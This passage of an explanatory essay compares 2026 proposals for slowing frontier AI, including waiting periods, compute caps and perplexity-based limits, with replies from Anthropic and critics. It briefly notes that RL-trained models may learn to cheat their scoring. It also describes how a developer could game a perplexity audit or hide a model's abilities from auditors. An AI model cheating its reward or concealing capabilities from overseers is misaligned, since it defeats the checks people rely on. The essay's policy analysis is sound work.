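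Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down. Amodei rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, a concern that Lifland's fallback partly addresses. They disagree partly about whether an early pause would make China more willing to negotiate, which neither can know in advance.

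The delays that waiting periods would cause support Lifland's view that an agreement is needed. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If each new model doubles the speed of research, each wait sets a developer back by half its length. Six waits of 14 days would then take 42 days off the lead, leaving most of it intact. Six waits of 90 days would take off 270 days, or about nine months, and could let a Chinese developer with no waiting period take the lead. A wait long enough to help a great deal therefore requires either China's cooperation or a longer lead.

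Amodei wants to lengthen the lead over China. Mowshowitz asks Congress to pass three bills to restrain China: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. They could give American companies more time to work on safety, but restraining China doesn't make those companies use the time that way.

Lifland also disagrees with the fifth principle, under which a model's progress would depend on whether its safety had kept up. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. Inspectors could check a cap by counting, whereas nobody has a reliable way to decide whether safety has improved enough. But a cap slows careful and careless companies equally, so it gives a company less reason to improve its safeguards.

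### OpenAI's proposed limits

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The education writer Stephen Downes called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). His criticism is too harsh if somebody independent decides when the safeguards are sufficient, but close to the truth if developers decide for themselves.

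The yardstick they suggest comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, he argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Before each new fragment of a word, the model gives a probability to every possible fragment. If it gave the correct fragments the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

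loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI tests its models on some of its own code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and says OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability of the correct fragment rose from 37% to 47%. The gain compounds over a long text, so the better model would assign a correct passage of 100 fragments about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 would.

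Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Limits on computing power get weaker as algorithms improve, but a limit on perplexity avoids this problem because it applies to the result, however the developer achieved it.

The limits would have to be close together. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate from 13 of OpenAI's models that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Developers would reach a limit 0.02 below the best current model's loss in about seven weeks at the new pace, compared with about 11 months at the old one.

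### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees with OpenAI that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

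The main problem with a limit on loss is that loss measures only pretraining, while much of a model's ability now comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A limit on loss would have missed this 22-point gap. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on its capability index before October 2025, so on that scale the gap equals about a year and a half of progress.

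Kaplan expects companies that reach a limit on pretraining to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", as The Rupture Brief quotes him. That concern is reasonable, since a model trained to earn high scores may learn to cheat the scoring. It also applies to Anthropic's six-week delay, which covers only pretraining, so Anthropic could use the freed computing power for reinforcement learning during those weeks.

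Companies could also use their time at a limit to find better training methods. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), calls the result an overhang, meaning progress that a company has made but not yet used. If the limit ended, or somebody stole the methods, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, including the waiting period. They still think the time gained is usually worth it, and would prefer to restrict research on pre-training methods as well.

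A developer could also cheat on the measure. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. A single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, so the model would appear incapable. Auditors would notice this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate changes to a company's training methods. Larsen and colleagues want competent outsiders to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

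Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own private code, so their figures are not comparable. Pachocki acknowledges this, and also that loss figures don't account for later training or show which dangerous things a model can do, and that nobody knows how low loss can go. Comparability is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one set of test data for all the companies. METR is a plausible candidate to run the test because it already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

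Larsen and colleagues conclude that a perplexity limit would be better than nothing but worse than several other ways of slowing down. It would also complement Amodei's waiting period. The limit would stop companies from pretraining much stronger models but let existing ones work on their successors, while the wait would do the opposite. Neither would cap how much AI research a company's older models could do.

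Pachocki went further in an interview with MIT Technology Review published on 7 December, saying "We must establish a stopping point." According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside body to check whether companies respect the limits, whereas Kaplan's reply includes embedded evaluators. The two companies now agree publicly that progress should at some point wait for safety, but not on a number, a shared test or anyone to enforce the result.
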